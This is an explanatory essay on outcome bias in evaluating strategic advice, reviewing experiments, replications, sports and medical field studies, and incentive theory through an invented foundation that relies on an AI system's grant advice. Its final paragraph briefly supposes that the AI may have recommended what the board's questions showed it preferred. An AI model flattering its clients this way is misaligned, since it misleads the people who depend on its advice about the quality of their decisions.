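# Outcome bias when judging the quality of strategic advice

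## What does it mean to judge advice by its outcome?

Outcome bias is the tendency to rate a decision by its result when the result adds nothing relevant to what the judge already knows. Modern study of it began with Baron and Hershey's *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (1988), which mostly concerned medical decisions and gambles. People who read about a risky operation think better of the physician who ordered it if the patient lives, even when they know the same odds the physician knew. The same problem arises with advice, and it is especially awkward with strategic advice, meaning recommendations about large and rarely repeated choices, such as whether to go to war or which line of research to fund.

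In an invented example, a foundation has $100 million to spend on finding a treatment for a disease and six research approaches to choose from. It asks an AI system for advice, and the system recommends putting $80 million into one approach. The board agrees, and five years later a large trial shows that the resulting treatment works. The board now wants to rely on the system for the next round of grants. What has the board learned about the quality of the advice?

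Suppose a foundation was advised to concentrate its money on one approach to a new treatment, and the trial succeeded. The board learns less about the quality of the advice from that success than it probably thinks, because both good and poor advice can lead to it. Say the foundation values the new treatment at 100 and a failure at zero. Spreading the money evenly would have given it a 60% chance of a more modest advance worth 60, for an expected value of 0.6 × 60 = 36. If the evidence at the time gave the favoured approach a 30% chance, concentrating the money had an expected value of 0.3 × 100 = 30. The advice was then poor, even though it would have succeeded three times in ten. If the evidence supported a 45% chance, the expected value was 45 and the advice was good, even though it would have failed more often than not.

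People often call a decision "bad" when they mean that it ended badly. Decision quality is how good a choice was, given the information, odds and stakes the decision maker had at the time. The outcome is what happened afterwards, which also depends on how uncertain events turned out. Outcome evaluation grades advice by what happened after somebody followed it, while process evaluation grades it by the evidence and reasoning behind it, regardless of the result. Both are attempts to measure decision quality, and both can be inaccurate. For example, a board that reads the AI system's argument and finds it convincing has carried out a process evaluation, but the argument may still be unsound.

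Jay Russo and Paul Schoemaker, in their book *Winning Decisions*, gave names to the four combinations of process and outcome. Mauboussin (2007), in *More Than You Know*, a book on investing, reprints their table:

| | Good outcome | Bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **Good process** | Deserved success | Bad break |
| **Bad process** | Dumb luck | Poetic justice |

Mauboussin illustrates dumb luck with a story from the baseball executive Paul DePodesta, who was playing blackjack next to a man holding seventeen. The man asked for another card, although nine of the thirteen card ranks would have taken him over twenty-one and lost him the hand. He drew a four, and the dealer said "Nice hit." The foundation's success was also dumb luck if the true figure was 30%, but it was "deserved success" if the figure was 45%. The board knows the outcome (the column) from the trial, but to decide whether to trust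 the system again, it needs to know the quality of the process (the row).

In a panel discussion published in 1984, which Baron and Hershey quote, the psychologist Ward Edwards argued that every real decision is a bet, because nobody who makes one knows how it will turn out. He said a bet should be judged by its odds and by what the bettor stood to win or lose. Edwards called this a very familiar elementary point, and decision analysts do regard it as one.

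### Three classes of information, two routes to a rating

People can sensibly use outcomes when judging decisions. To define outcome bias in a way that allows for this, Baron and Hershey sorted information about the possible outcomes and their probabilities by who has it. Actor Information is what only the decision maker knew when deciding. With advice, the actor is the adviser, and "private information" is a plainer name for what only the adviser knew. Judge Information is what only the judge knows when evaluating, and Joint Information is what both have. In the cases that interested Baron and Hershey, the outcome is Judge Information because it arrives after the decision.

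For the foundation, the Joint Information includes the published trials that both the board and the AI system have read, along with any probability the system stated. The successful trial five years later is Judge Information. The private information is whatever the system drew on that the board has never seen. With an AI system, this could include thousands of papers.

A result can partly reveal the decision maker's private information, and to that extent a judge may fairly take the result into account. A clean test for bias therefore has to remove private information. Baron and Hershey did so by stating the probabilities and, in several of the experiments, telling their subjects that the decision maker had no further relevant information. The subjects then had only Joint Information and the outcome to judge by. If ratings still depend on the outcome under those conditions, the judges are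 biased. Ratings did depend on it when the survey project *Twin-2K-500* (2025) reran one of the medical cases on over 2,000 people, who rated a decision to operate 1.66 on a scale from −3 to 3 if the patient lived and 0.88 if he died.

Baron and Hershey also drew a small diagram of how knowledge of an outcome can reach a judge's rating. It has two routes:

- outcome → rating of the decision
- outcome → judged probability of that outcome → rating of the decision

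Outcome bias, in their sense, occurs when knowing the outcome directly affects how people judge the advice. The outcome can also affect their judgment indirectly through hindsight bias, which is believing, once the result is known, that it was more predictable than it was. Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated hindsight bias in 1975 by telling people how a story ended and asking what probability other readers who didn't know the ending would give it. Their estimates were higher than the probabilities those other readers actually gave.

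A member of the foundation's board shows hindsight bias if she says after the trial that this was always the obvious approach and that anyone could have seen it would work. Another member shows outcome bias if he remembers that the chance was 30% and that spreading the money was the better bet, but still calls the advice brilliant. Hindsight bias doesn't necessarily favour the adviser, because if anyone could have seen that the approach would work, the foundation had little need for an AI system to suggest it.

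Blank, Diedenhofen and Musch (2015), in *Looking back on the London Olympics*, distinguish hindsight bias, an error of belief about how foreseeable an event was, from outcome bias, an error of evaluation. Hindsight bias requires only knowing that the event happened, while outcome bias depends on whether the event was good or bad. They doubted that outcomes affect ratings through hindsight, as the longer route in the diagram implies, and tested this with an online survey in Britain and Germany about two weeks after the 2012 Games closed. The 282 respondents with usable answers rated the Games, said how foreseeable their success or failure had been, and rated the International Olympic Committee's 2005 decision to choose London. People who thought the Games had gone well rated the decision more highly, and so, separately, did people who thought a good Games foreseeable. The indirect effect of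 the Games' perceived success on ratings of the decision, through foreseeability, was close to zero, at 0.04 of a point in the British sample and 0.03 in the German one, on four-point scales.

This is fairly weak evidence about causes. Nobody can assign people at random to a good or a bad Olympics, and somebody who simply likes London might rate both the Games and the decision highly. Experiments point the other way in at least one area. Kneer and Skoczeń, in *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, ran ten preregistered experiments with 2,043 participants and found that a harmful outcome raised people's estimate of how probable the harm had been, and through that estimate their judgements of negligence and blame. Blank and colleagues themselves expected the answer to vary from case to case, which seems right. (There is also a dispute over the word "bias": Hedden, in *Hindsight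 Bias is not a Bias*, argues that the shift in judged probability is often rational.)

Writing down the odds beforehand helps guard against hindsight bias, but only partly against outcome bias. If the foundation's board had recorded the 30% before the trial began, its members would find it harder to persuade themselves later that success was nearly certain. But Baron and Hershey's subjects had the odds in front of them, and the outcome still affected their ratings.

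Moral luck is a separate problem about blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) defines it as occurring when it is correct to judge someone morally even though much of what they are judged for is beyond their control. Baron and Hershey kept it out of their experiments by asking about the quality of the thinking, because there can be good reasons to punish worse consequences more heavily even when two people decided equally well.

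### Why strategic advice is exposed

A casino can safely judge its bets by its takings because it makes so many bets, at known odds, that luck averages out. In *Strategy Is Only Partly an Illusion*, Friedman and Zeckhauser contrast foreign policy with poker, where a few hands are weak evidence of who plays well, but winnings over many hands are a reliable sign of skill and easy to count. They argue that most high-stakes foreign policy decisions arise in unique circumstances, without a large set of similar cases from which to work out the odds, and that there is no agreed unit for adding up the results.

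Small samples alone make outcomes an unreliable guide to an adviser's skill. A strategic adviser might make only ten major recommendations in a whole career. Someone whose advice is no better than a coin toss has about a 17% chance of being right at least seven times out of ten. A better adviser, who is right 60% of the time, has only about a 38% chance. A client who keeps only advisers with at least seven successes will therefore dismiss most of the better ones and keep many who are no better than a coin toss.

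Counting successes also ignores what was at stake. Friedman and Zeckhauser imagine a choice between a 60% chance of $10 and a 20% chance of $100. The first is worth $6 on average and the second $20, so anyone not highly averse to risk should take the second. Yet an adviser who always recommends the first will be right three times as often as one who always recommends the second. In poker, measuring success by the size of the winnings corrects for this. Foreign policy is much harder to score this way. In their example, judging Jimmy Carter's record would mean weighing the failed attempt to rescue the American hostages in Iran, in which eight servicemen died and the country's reputation suffered an unknown amount of damage, against the success of the Camp David Accords.

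The outcome of advice can take years to emerge, and the verdict can depend on when the judgment is made. President Obama announced the Afghan Surge, which sent 30,000 more American soldiers to Afghanistan, in December 2009. It recaptured important territory at first, but observers came to regard it as a strategic failure because it did not contain the Taliban insurgency. Many other things also happen over such a period, and each is a possible cause of the result. The foundation's treatment may have worked because the approach was promising, or because an unusually good laboratory happened to take the grant. After five years, the AI system that gave the advice will probably have been through several versions, so the board would be applying its verdict to a different model.

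The outcome of the rejected option is also usually unknown. In some of Baron and Hershey's gambles, the experimenters could tell subjects what the other option would have paid, because a roulette wheel determined both results. They remarked that this was impossible in their medical cases, where the outcome of the rejected choice is usually unknown. The problem is worse in strategy. Friedman and Zeckhauser point out that to show Lyndon Johnson was wrong to send combat troops to Vietnam, a critic would need at least four quantities: the chance that escalation would preserve a non-communist South Vietnam, the expected cost of the war, the chance that a collapse in Saigon would set off communist uprisings elsewhere, and the cost to the United States if it did. None of these can be learned from what happened. Similarly, the foundation will never learn what $80 million would have bought from the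 other five approaches.

Finally, the adviser may not be the person who decides. Before the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden's compound in Pakistan, the head of the CIA's bin Laden unit put the chance that he was there at 95%, the agency's deputy director said 60%, and a team with orders to be sceptical said about 40%. Obama called it fifty-fifty and sent the soldiers, and bin Laden was there. The raid's success bears differently on each person's judgment. It hardly bears on whether killing bin Laden was worth a diplomatic crisis with Pakistan, which only the president could decide. The Surge, by contrast, turned out badly. Obama doubted that it would work but approved it, and most of his senior advisers supported it. A critic who judges that decision only by its failure misses the difference between his view and theirs.

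Baron and Hershey came closest to the adviser's situation in an experiment where a physician recommends an operation, the patient is sure to accept, and hospital staff outside the physician's control carry it out. They specified who would operate because, in a pilot version without that detail, some subjects had treated the patient's death as evidence about the physician's surgical skill. Clients can make a similar mistake when they carry out advice themselves, crediting or blaming the adviser for their own execution.

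In *Is Strategy an Illusion?* (2000), Betts answered ten critiques of the idea that strategy is practicable, but still judged the prospects of successfully carrying out any particular strategy to be weak at best. If he is right, good strategic advice often fails, as bad advice does, and a judge who marks down every failure will mark down many sound advisers.

The same problem has long applied to advice from generals and consultants. It has become more pressing because AI systems now advise on strategy and policy, and the usual ways of grading these systems do not work for such advice. An evaluator can run a model's code or check its proof, but grading its advice on what to fund would require a key of correct choices. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), a study of decision-making by large language models, found no credible way to produce such a key under realistic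 experimental conditions. A key of outcomes is easier to get, but the paper argues that it measures the wrong thing except under strong assumptions, for instance that the decision maker has proper incentives and enough information to learn the objective probabilities. The foundation's system had six approaches and a published literature to go on, from which nobody could have learned the objective chance of success.

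## How strong is the evidence that people do it?

Experimenters have repeatedly found outcome bias, though the effect ranges from about three points on a hundred-point scale to more than a standard deviation. Studies of real decisions also suggest outcome bias, but there it is harder to rule out that the outcome gave the judges useful information. There does not seem to be a meta-analysis of the experiments, so readers can only estimate a typical effect size by comparing them directly.

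### The 1988 experiments

Baron and Hershey began with 20 undergraduates at the University of Pennsylvania. Each read 15 short medical cases and rated the decision in each from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In the best-known case, a 55-year-old man has had to stop work because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. The experimenters chose 8% after pilot work to make the decision look difficult. His physician decides to go ahead. The students rated that decision 0.85 on average if the operation succeeded and −0.05 if it failed and the man died.

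Across the seven pairs of cases that differed only in their ending, students rated the decision an average of 0.70 of a point higher when it succeeded. They rated the success higher in 44% of the comparisons, the failure higher in 9%, and both the same in the rest. Many students said they had remembered their earlier answer and repeated it, so having everyone read both endings probably understates how much the outcome matters to someone who sees only one. The outcome had no effect in one pair, in which a physician ordered a nearly worthless test for a foot infection and then treated the infection although the test was negative. Students rated the choice to test 1.15 if the treatment worked and 1.20 if it didn't, perhaps because the outcome had no obvious connection with the test.

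A second group of 41 students used a finer scale, from −30 to 30, and some of their cases concerned a test for cancer. A woman has a 5% chance of having the disease, and she and her physician agree to treat it immediately only if the chance is at least 20%. An X-ray would detect 80% of real cancers but would also flag 20% of healthy women. Out of 1,000 such women, 50 have cancer and the X-ray flags 40 of them, along with 190 of the 950 who are healthy. Even after a positive X-ray, the chance of cancer would be 40 in 230, or about 17%, which is still below the threshold. The X-ray therefore could not change the treatment, and since it carried costs and risks, the right decision was to skip it.

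The students wrongly rated ordering the useless X-ray above skipping it. They rated ordering it 16.8 if the woman turned out to be healthy and 11.2 if she had cancer, and rated skipping it −1.0 and −9.3 for the same outcomes. Outcome bias moved their ratings by six to eight points, while their mistake about the X-ray's value moved them by about twenty.

Readers of a medical case can suspect that the physician knew more than the story includes, so Baron and Hershey also gave 40 students roulette-wheel gambles. In one, a man can take $200 or an 80% chance of $300, which is worth $240 on average. The students rated his decision to gamble 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost.

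The result of the option he turned down also affected the ratings. When he took the safe $200, they rated the decision 15.1 if the gamble would have paid nothing and 9.3 if it would have paid $300. Over all the gambles, a better result for the man himself raised ratings by 9.9 points on average, and a worse result for the rejected option raised them by 5.0. This second effect usually doesn't affect strategic advisers, but it can. If another charity successfully funded one of the five approaches that the foundation had turned down, the board might well think less of its AI system's advice, even though its own grant had done no worse.

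Baron and Hershey thought that a result might affect judgments by drawing attention to the arguments it supports. A patient's death makes the risk of dying stand out, even to a judge who tries to rethink the case. To test this, they asked the students to rate the importance of reasons on each side, for instance that the operation might kill the patient, which would be worse than ten more years of pain. If the explanation was right, students would rate reasons for the decision as more important after a success. They did when a physician had chosen surgery, but not when the patient had chosen it or in the cancer cases. In the gambles, the importance ratings shifted with the man's own result but not with the result of the option he had turned down, although both had affected the ratings of his decision.

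Baron and Hershey could not explain the discrepancies between the medical cases, and concluded that attention accounts for only part of the bias. Even the positive results could have another explanation, because the students rated the reasons after rating the decision, and some may have been justifying a verdict they had already reached.

In the experiment on advice, 29 students judged a physician who recommends an operation that other people carry out. They rated the decision and also predicted the physician's future competence on a scale from 0 to 100, imagining that prospective patients would use the predictions to choose a physician. After a good result, ratings were 2.9 points higher on the 60-point decision scale and 3.4 points higher on the competence scale. In 62% of comparisons the student gave the same competence rating after both outcomes, and in one of the liver cases the rating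 was very slightly higher after a failure (73.6) than after a success (73.0). Predicting competence is close to the foundation board's question of whether to trust an adviser again, and the effect was fairly small. It would probably have been larger if Baron and Hershey had included people who thought that results ought to count. One such person treated luck as a lasting trait, writing that a good outcome shows that the physician "has good luck with his decisions".

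The last experiment is probably the most telling. Its subjects were 111 students in Baron's own course on thinking and decision-making, and each read only one ending to a story. They imagined another student choosing between two decks of cards on behalf of both of them. Each would win $20 if the card drawn was red. One was an ordinary deck, with 26 red cards and 26 black, and the other was a "mystery deck" with an unknown mix. In one version, the other student draws from the mystery deck first, puts the card back, and then switches to the ordinary deck.

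Whether the switch is sensible depends on the first card. A red card is evidence that the mystery deck contains a lot of red. If every mix was equally likely at first, the chance of a second red card is about two in three, so switching to a deck that offers one in two is a mistake. After a black card, switching is right. So a student who lost both draws had made a better decision than one who won both. Yet after two wins, 13 readers became more willing to let that student choose for them again and one became less willing. After two losses, three became more willing and 12 became less willing. About half of the readers in each group did not change their minds.

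### Larger samples

The 1988 experiments were small. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the one about the heart operation with 692 online respondents, and preregistered their hypotheses and analyses (*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*). Each respondent read only one ending and had to answer questions about the case correctly, including one about the death rate, before rating the decision. The physician's decision scored 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure. In a version where the patient himself decided, the scores were 1.76 and 0.90.

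Those gaps are 1.10 and 0.77 standard deviations. With a gap of 1.10, a randomly chosen person who read about a success would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 78% of the time. Ratings of the physician also varied much more after a death (a standard deviation of 1.55) than after a success (0.84). Some people evidently still approved of the decision after a death while others strongly disapproved, and the average rating stayed slightly favourable.

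The gap was smaller for patients than for physicians, as it had been in 1988. People may suspect that a physician knows things about the case that the story leaves out. If so, part of the gap for physicians reflects a reasonable inference, and the figure for patients is the better estimate of the bias. Or people may be reluctant to criticise a man who died as a result of his own decision. Both explanations fit these data.

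Aiyer and colleagues also asked respondents whether most people would have chosen the operation. Those who read about a success agreed more strongly (4.04 on a five-point scale, against 3.78). In an exploratory analysis, this belief appeared to account for roughly 15% of the effect. Their measures of responsibility and the importance of outcomes did not help explain the effect.

*Twin-2K-500* used a slightly different test, in which the two groups read different odds. People who learned that the patient had lived read that the operation kills 8% of patients, while those who learned that he had died read that it kills 2%. The second group was therefore judging the better decision, but still rated it lower. If the respondents paid any attention to the odds, the gap of 0.78 between the two averages understates the effect of the result. When the same people judged the same case about four weeks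 later, the gap was 0.60.

They also had a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, answer as each respondent would, based on that person's other survey answers. The simulated respondents all approved of the operation, with no significant gap between the endings. They may have been simulated with too much trust in doctors to reveal any outcome bias, since only 4% of them refused a risky vaccine that about 45% of the real respondents turned down.

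The effect was smaller among students in Barcelona. In *The limits of the foreign language effect on decision-making*, Vives, Aparici and Costa (2018) tested whether people judge more carefully when reading in a foreign language by giving the heart case to native Spanish speakers in either Spanish or English. The language made no clear difference. Among 684 students who read one ending each, a success raised the rating by 0.42 points in Spanish and 0.54 in English on a seven-point scale. Among another 176 students who read both endings, it raised the rating by 0.37 and 0.48 points, respectively.

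All these ratings of the physician fit roughly on one scale, from −3 to 3, although the labels on the original scales differed a little:

| Source | Respondents | Endings each person read | After success | After failure | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baron and Hershey, first experiment | 20 | both | 0.85 | −0.05 | 0.90 |
| Baron and Hershey, second experiment | 41 | both | 1.99 | 1.57 | 0.42 |
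| Baron and Hershey, advising physician | 29 | both | 1.86 | 1.56 | 0.30 |
| Vives and colleagues, in Spanish | 346 | one | 1.54 | 1.12 | 0.42 |
| Vives and colleagues, in English | 338 | one | 1.44 | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| Aiyer and colleagues | 345 | one | 1.81 | 0.45 | 1.36 |
| *Twin-2K-500* | 2,058 | one | 1.66 | 0.88 | 0.78 |

The gap is positive in all seven rows, but the largest is more than four times the smallest. The *Twin-2K-500* gap is about 0.6 standard deviations, which seems a reasonable middle estimate for this case. However, all the rows use the same story about a heart operation, so they are weak evidence of how large the effect would be for decisions about a budget or a war.

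Vives and colleagues also had people judge their own financial decisions. Their 159 participants imagined investing €5,000 through one of two brokers, one with a 43% chance of success and the other with a 54% chance. Twenty minutes later they learned that they had gained or lost €750. Those who worked in Spanish rated their decision 6.28 out of 7 after a gain and 4.93 after a loss, while those who worked in English rated theirs 6.36 and 3.92. Private information can't explain the difference between ratings after gains and losses, because the judge and the decision maker were the same person. Memory might explain some of it, since many participants no longer remembered the odds accurately.

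Berthet (2021), in *The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases*, set a harder test by pairing poor decisions with good results and good decisions with bad results. In one poor decision, a student goes to a party two days before an important exam, stays until the early hours, and passes. In one good decision, a student stuck in traffic gets out and walks to an exam as fast as he can, but arrives too late to sit it. In a first study, 157 French undergraduates rated the poor decisions an average of 0.11 points higher than the good ones on a six-point scale. That difference is close to zero, but anyone who ignored the results would have rated the good decisions clearly higher.

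In a second study, which used more cases, 104 older participants rated the lucky poor decisions 0.77 of a point higher. Both figures depend on Berthet's view of which decisions were good, and a reader could reasonably object that the student in traffic should have left home earlier.

Clear null results are hard to find, perhaps partly because of selective publication. Journal review is itself prone to outcome bias. Aiyer and colleagues describe an experiment in which Emerson and colleagues (2010) gave peer reviewers two versions of a fabricated manuscript that differed only in their findings. Reviewers were more inclined to recommend the version with a positive finding. The preregistered replication and *Twin-2K-500* offer the best protection against this problem. *Twin-2K-500* ran the heart case alongside 15 other standard experiments and reported the ones that failed to replicate.

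### A bias or a different standard?

Most people in the large replication thought that results should count. Aiyer and colleagues asked them whether the outcome should be taken into account when evaluating a decision, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely yes). The averages in the four groups ranged from 4.13 to 4.49, and only 44 of 705 people answered 1 or 2. Baron and Hershey had found nearly the opposite. When they asked eight of the students in their first experiment a similar question, seven said that results should not count and one was unsure. If most people sincerely believe that a good decision is one that turns out well, it seems presumptuous to call their ratings biased, since they could be answering a different question from the one the researchers meant.

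However, the 1988 students had read both endings, so they could see that counting the result meant giving the same choice two different ratings. The 2023 respondents had read only one ending and had just given a rating they might want to defend. Those who read about a success also attached more importance to outcomes (4.44) than those who read about a failure (4.20), which would be odd if they were reporting a general principle. And only 116 of the 705 respondents mentioned the outcome when they explained their rating. So their support for counting results may be fairly weak.

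Some people show outcome bias even by their own standards. The 44 respondents who said that outcomes should not count still rated the decision 1.71 after a success and 0.96 after a failure. The estimated effect is imprecise because the group is so small (0.64 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from 0.21 to 1.08), but it agrees with the 1988 results. The seven students who said then that outcomes should not count also showed the bias, as did the 29 who said so in the experiment on advice. Four students said that they did not take the outcome into account, but all four had given higher average ratings to the successes.

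The stronger reason for calling this effect a bias is that it extends to predictions. People can define a "good decision" as they like, but who will choose better next time is a question of fact, and one lucky draw at known odds is no evidence about it. Baron and Hershey's students nevertheless predicted greater competence from physicians whose patients had lived, and the students in Baron's class preferred to let the person who had won choose for them. The foundation's board would be making the same kind of prediction if it used its rating of the first recommendation to decide whether to rely on the AI system for the second. A different standard might be appropriate if the board only wanted to decide how grateful to be.

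Another defence of the judges is that they may not believe what the experimenter tells them. In ordinary life a bad result often points to something the decision maker overlooked, and people may carry that suspicion into a laboratory. Baron and Hershey accepted that this could be happening, but still counted it as a bias unless the judge has a good reason for disbelief. The defence is weak in the cases with roulette wheels, where there is nothing to overlook.

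### Clients who know the odds

An adviser's client usually has money at stake, and might judge more carefully than a student filling in a questionnaire. Three experiments on financial agents tested this. In the first, at Tilburg in the Netherlands, 67 pairs of students played an investment game for five rounds. In each pair, the client owned 100 points and the agent decided how many to put into a risky asset. The asset had a one in three chance of a 250% profit and a two in three chance of losing everything, for an expected return of about 17%. The client knew these odds and saw how much the agent had invested, and could then reward the agent with up to 100 points from a separate fund.

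In 33 of the pairs, the client chose the reward after seeing the result, and gave an average of 28.78 points when the draw was lucky and 10.54 when it was not. In the other 34 pairs, the client had to set the reward before the draw, and the averages were 18.72 and 18.94. The similar averages in this second group show that the agents who later had good luck were not doing anything else that clients liked. Clients also had a selfish reason to reward good choices rather than good luck, since the same agent would invest for them again in the next round.

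The second experiment used a hypothetical adviser and no rewards, so lucky clients could not simply have been sharing their winnings. Each of 297 Americans read that the adviser had put either $1,500 or $8,500 of their $10,000 into the same risky asset, and rated their satisfaction with the decision on a seven-point scale. Those who knew the result rated their satisfaction with it separately. Before any result, people were more satisfied with the $1,500 investment (4.39) than with the $8,500 one (2.39). A lucky result raised satisfaction with the decision for both investments, even though people could rate the result separately. An unlucky result lowered it by less, and for the $1,500 investment the drop was not statistically significant.

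In the third experiment, in Heidelberg, 162 clients first asked for one of five strategies, from very conservative to aggressive growth. After seeing what their agent had invested and how it had turned out, they sent a message saying how satisfied they were with the decision. Clients were more satisfied on average when the agent had departed from their request and won (1.1, on a scale where zero is neutral) than when the agent had followed it and lost (0.6). Some clients may not have noticed that the agent had departed from their request, because they had to work out for themselves whether the amount invested fitted a word like "balanced". Still, the result suggests that clear instructions may not protect an adviser from bad luck.

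### Coaches, footballers and anaesthetists

Outside the laboratory, people aren't told the odds, so researchers have looked for situations, such as close games, where chance alone decides between success and failure. In *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked*, Lefgren, Platt and Price (2011) found that professional American football coaches were more likely to revise their strategy after a loss than after a win, even when the loss was narrow. The published version found the same pattern among professional basketball coaches, using data from over 20,000 games according to *The Blame Game*, a Behavioral Scientist article by one of the three researchers.

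Teams that lose by a point have generally played about as well as teams that win by a point, so a coach judging his strategy should treat the two results almost alike. Yet coaches made more changes after the loss, even when everyone had expected the team to lose. They also responded to things their team could not influence, such as the opponents' free throws, which no defender may obstruct. Dawn's *Sometimes you win, sometimes you lose* (2014) reported that if the opponents made 80% of their free throws rather than 70%, the coach was half a percentage point more likely to change his starting line-up for the next game. That effect is tiny, though free throws are only a small part of a game. The total effect may be larger. BYU News reported the economists' estimate that hasty changes led to about one extra loss per team each season.

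Comparing narrow wins with narrow losses controls well for skill. It also controls fairly well for private information, because what a coach knows about injuries or morale should be much the same after a one-point win as after a one-point loss. But it cannot separate what the coach believes from what he has to be seen to do. A coach who fears for his job may change the line-up to satisfy an owner who judges by results, in which case the bias is the owner's. In both cases, the team changes its strategy for no good reason.

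In *Fooled by Performance Randomness*, Gauriot and Page (2019) compared football shots that hit the frame of the goal and went in with shots from similar positions that hit the frame and stayed out. They gave the number of shots that hit the frame as more than 13,000 in an article for The Conversation. According to the University of Technology Sydney (2019), where Page taught, there was no significant difference in average performance between the players who scored off a post and those who didn't. But the scorers got significantly more playing time in the next match, and higher ratings from journalists and fans. The benefit was greatest for up-and-coming players and for goals that decided the match.

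This design rules out skill about as well as any field study could. It is weaker evidence about how people judge decisions, because a shot is a performance and the managers were not judging whether the player had been right to take it. Managers may also have good reasons to favour a lucky scorer, for example if scoring makes a player more confident and he then plays better. And the managers may have misjudged the odds. Hong and Henrich (2026), in *Chance Neglect in Performance Judgments*, found in a series of experiments that people underestimate the part chance plays in success and failure. Field data of this kind do not separate managers who mistakenly think that scoring off the post takes skill from those who know it was luck and reward it anyway.

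Medicine has the advantage that researchers can change the outcome of a case and keep everything else the same. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, took 21 real cases in which an anaesthetic had harmed a patient. They wrote a second version of each, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent, and asked 112 practising anaesthetists to judge whether the care had been appropriate. The anaesthetists judged the same care more harshly when the injury was permanent. The cases came from a study of insurance claims that has relied on reviewers like these to decide how far substandard care was to blame, according to *Mortality/Morbidity Committee Reviews International Safety Studies*, a report from the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation.

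These judges were experts in their own field, and random assignment means that the injury is the only part of the written cases that can explain the difference. But a case summary leaves things out, and nobody had told the reviewers the odds of each injury. An experienced anaesthetist might infer from a permanent injury that the patient had gone without oxygen for longer than the notes recorded. Some of the harshness could then come from a sensible guess about what the physician did, an inference that Baron and Hershey's roulette wheels were designed to prevent.

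## When should a result change our opinion of the adviser?

A result is evidence about an adviser if good advice would have been more likely to lead to it than poor advice. We learn nothing about a gambler from one spin of a roulette wheel at known odds. But clients of real advisers rarely know the odds, and Baron and Hershey never claimed that people should ignore results. They thought it reasonable to start by supposing that a decision was bad if all we know about it is that it ended in something like a space-shuttle accident.

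Four years later, in *Judgment by outcomes*, the same two researchers asked when such judgments are justified (Hershey and Baron, 1992). In a reply, *Judgment by Outcomes*, Lipshitz (1995) took them to be arguing that research had failed to establish that judging by outcomes is a bias. Lipshitz objected that their criticism relied on a probabilistic version of "affirming the consequent", the fallacy of reasoning that because rain wets the grass, wet grass means that it rained. Applied to advice, this would mean reasoning that because bad advice tends to fail, advice that failed was bad. This is a fallacy if the failure is treated as proof, but the failure is still evidence that the advice was bad, provided that bad advice fails more often than good advice.

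### What a result can add

A result can reveal some of the adviser's private information. Suppose the foundation's board cannot tell whether the papers its AI system read gave the favoured approach a 30% chance of success, which would make the advice poor, or a 45% chance, which would make it good. The board thinks the two equally likely. A success is one and a half times as likely if the chance was 45%, so the successful trial is weak evidence that the advice was good, and should raise the board's confidence in it from 50% to 60%. Had the trial failed, that confidence should have fallen to 44%.

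Results can also correct a mistaken view of the odds, as the first card from the mystery deck could. Baron and Hershey noted that this helps only within a series of similar decisions. We also learn mainly about the deck, and only indirectly about whoever chose it. The successful trial would be a good reason to fund the same approach further, even if the AI system had recommended it by mistake.

Finally, results are hard to fake. An adviser can choose which papers to cite, but usually has far less control over whether a treatment works. Baron and Hershey thought that judging by outcomes was most useful when the decision maker knew much more than the judge, especially if the decision maker also had a motive to deceive the judge.

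This last reason can justify paying an adviser by results even when the client learns nothing from them. Holmström's *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), his Nobel lecture, describes a model in which a worker chooses between high and low effort and the employer sees only the output. The employer sets the pay so that the worker will choose high effort, so she knows that effort was high before she sees any output. Yet the best contract still pays more for outputs that high effort makes more likely and less for the others, as if she were using the output to infer the worker's effort. If she stopped paying less for bad results, the worker would have no reason to try. So a client might sensibly withhold a bonus after an unlucky failure without thinking any worse of the adviser.

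### The informativeness principle

The general rule for when a piece of evidence is worth using comes from Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*. His model concerns hidden effort, but the same condition applies to the hidden quality of advice. Let *e* be the quality of the advice, *x* what the client already knows about it, and *y* the result. The result is worthless as evidence about *e* if

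f(x, y | e) = g(x | e) × h(y | x)

The left side is the probability of seeing both *x* and *y* when the advice has quality *e*. The right side splits it into two parts, and *e* appears only in the first. Once the client knows *x*, the chance of each result is the same whether the advice was good or bad. If the probability cannot be split this way, the result adds information about the advice, and Holmstrom proved that the best contract would then use it. This is called the informativeness principle. It also gives a precise criterion for outcome bias, which people show when they let *y* affect their rating even though the equation holds.

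A plan's failure may be evidence against the adviser even when the scale of the failure is not. With burglary insurance, for example, precautions make a burglary less likely but may not affect how much the burglar takes. In that case, a burglary is evidence that the policyholder was careless, but the size of the loss is no further evidence of this, so the best policy charges a fixed deductible and covers the rest.

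Information about causes matters for the same reason. Holmstrom considers a repairman whose machine may break down because of a part he maintains or a part he cannot control. If the machine runs equally long either way, he should earn more when the part outside his control failed. Comparing someone with others who faced the same conditions can also help filter out luck. If all six approaches to the disease had failed that year because a regulator halted every trial, the foundation's failure would be little evidence about its AI system.

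A better result can even be evidence of worse advice. Suppose careful investment advice earns 2% in a bad year and 12% in a good one, while careless advice earns 0% and 10%. A client who earns 10% has reason to think the advice was careless, while one who earns 2% has reason to think it was careful. This happens because a high return can mainly reflect a good year. Holmström discusses this possibility in his lecture as a surprising feature of the model.

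The original proof considers only small departures from the effort the employer wants, which limits how well it applies to strategy. Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb (2019), in *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach*, point out that many choices, including the choice of a corporate strategy, cannot be ordered from less to more. In one of their examples, a manager can invest in a project the firm understands, shirk, or spend the firm's money on a "pie-in-the-sky" project that interests him personally. A record of his hours in the office would expose shirking, but the firm would need an audit to detect the pet project. They prove that, outside some rare special cases, a signal has value if it helps distinguish the desired action from every alternative.

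The foundation's AI system might likewise have recommended the approach because the evidence supported it, because it misread several trials, or because the board's questions revealed which approach the board preferred. The approach's success is some evidence against a misreading, but hardly any against flattery if the board's preferred approach happened to be sound.

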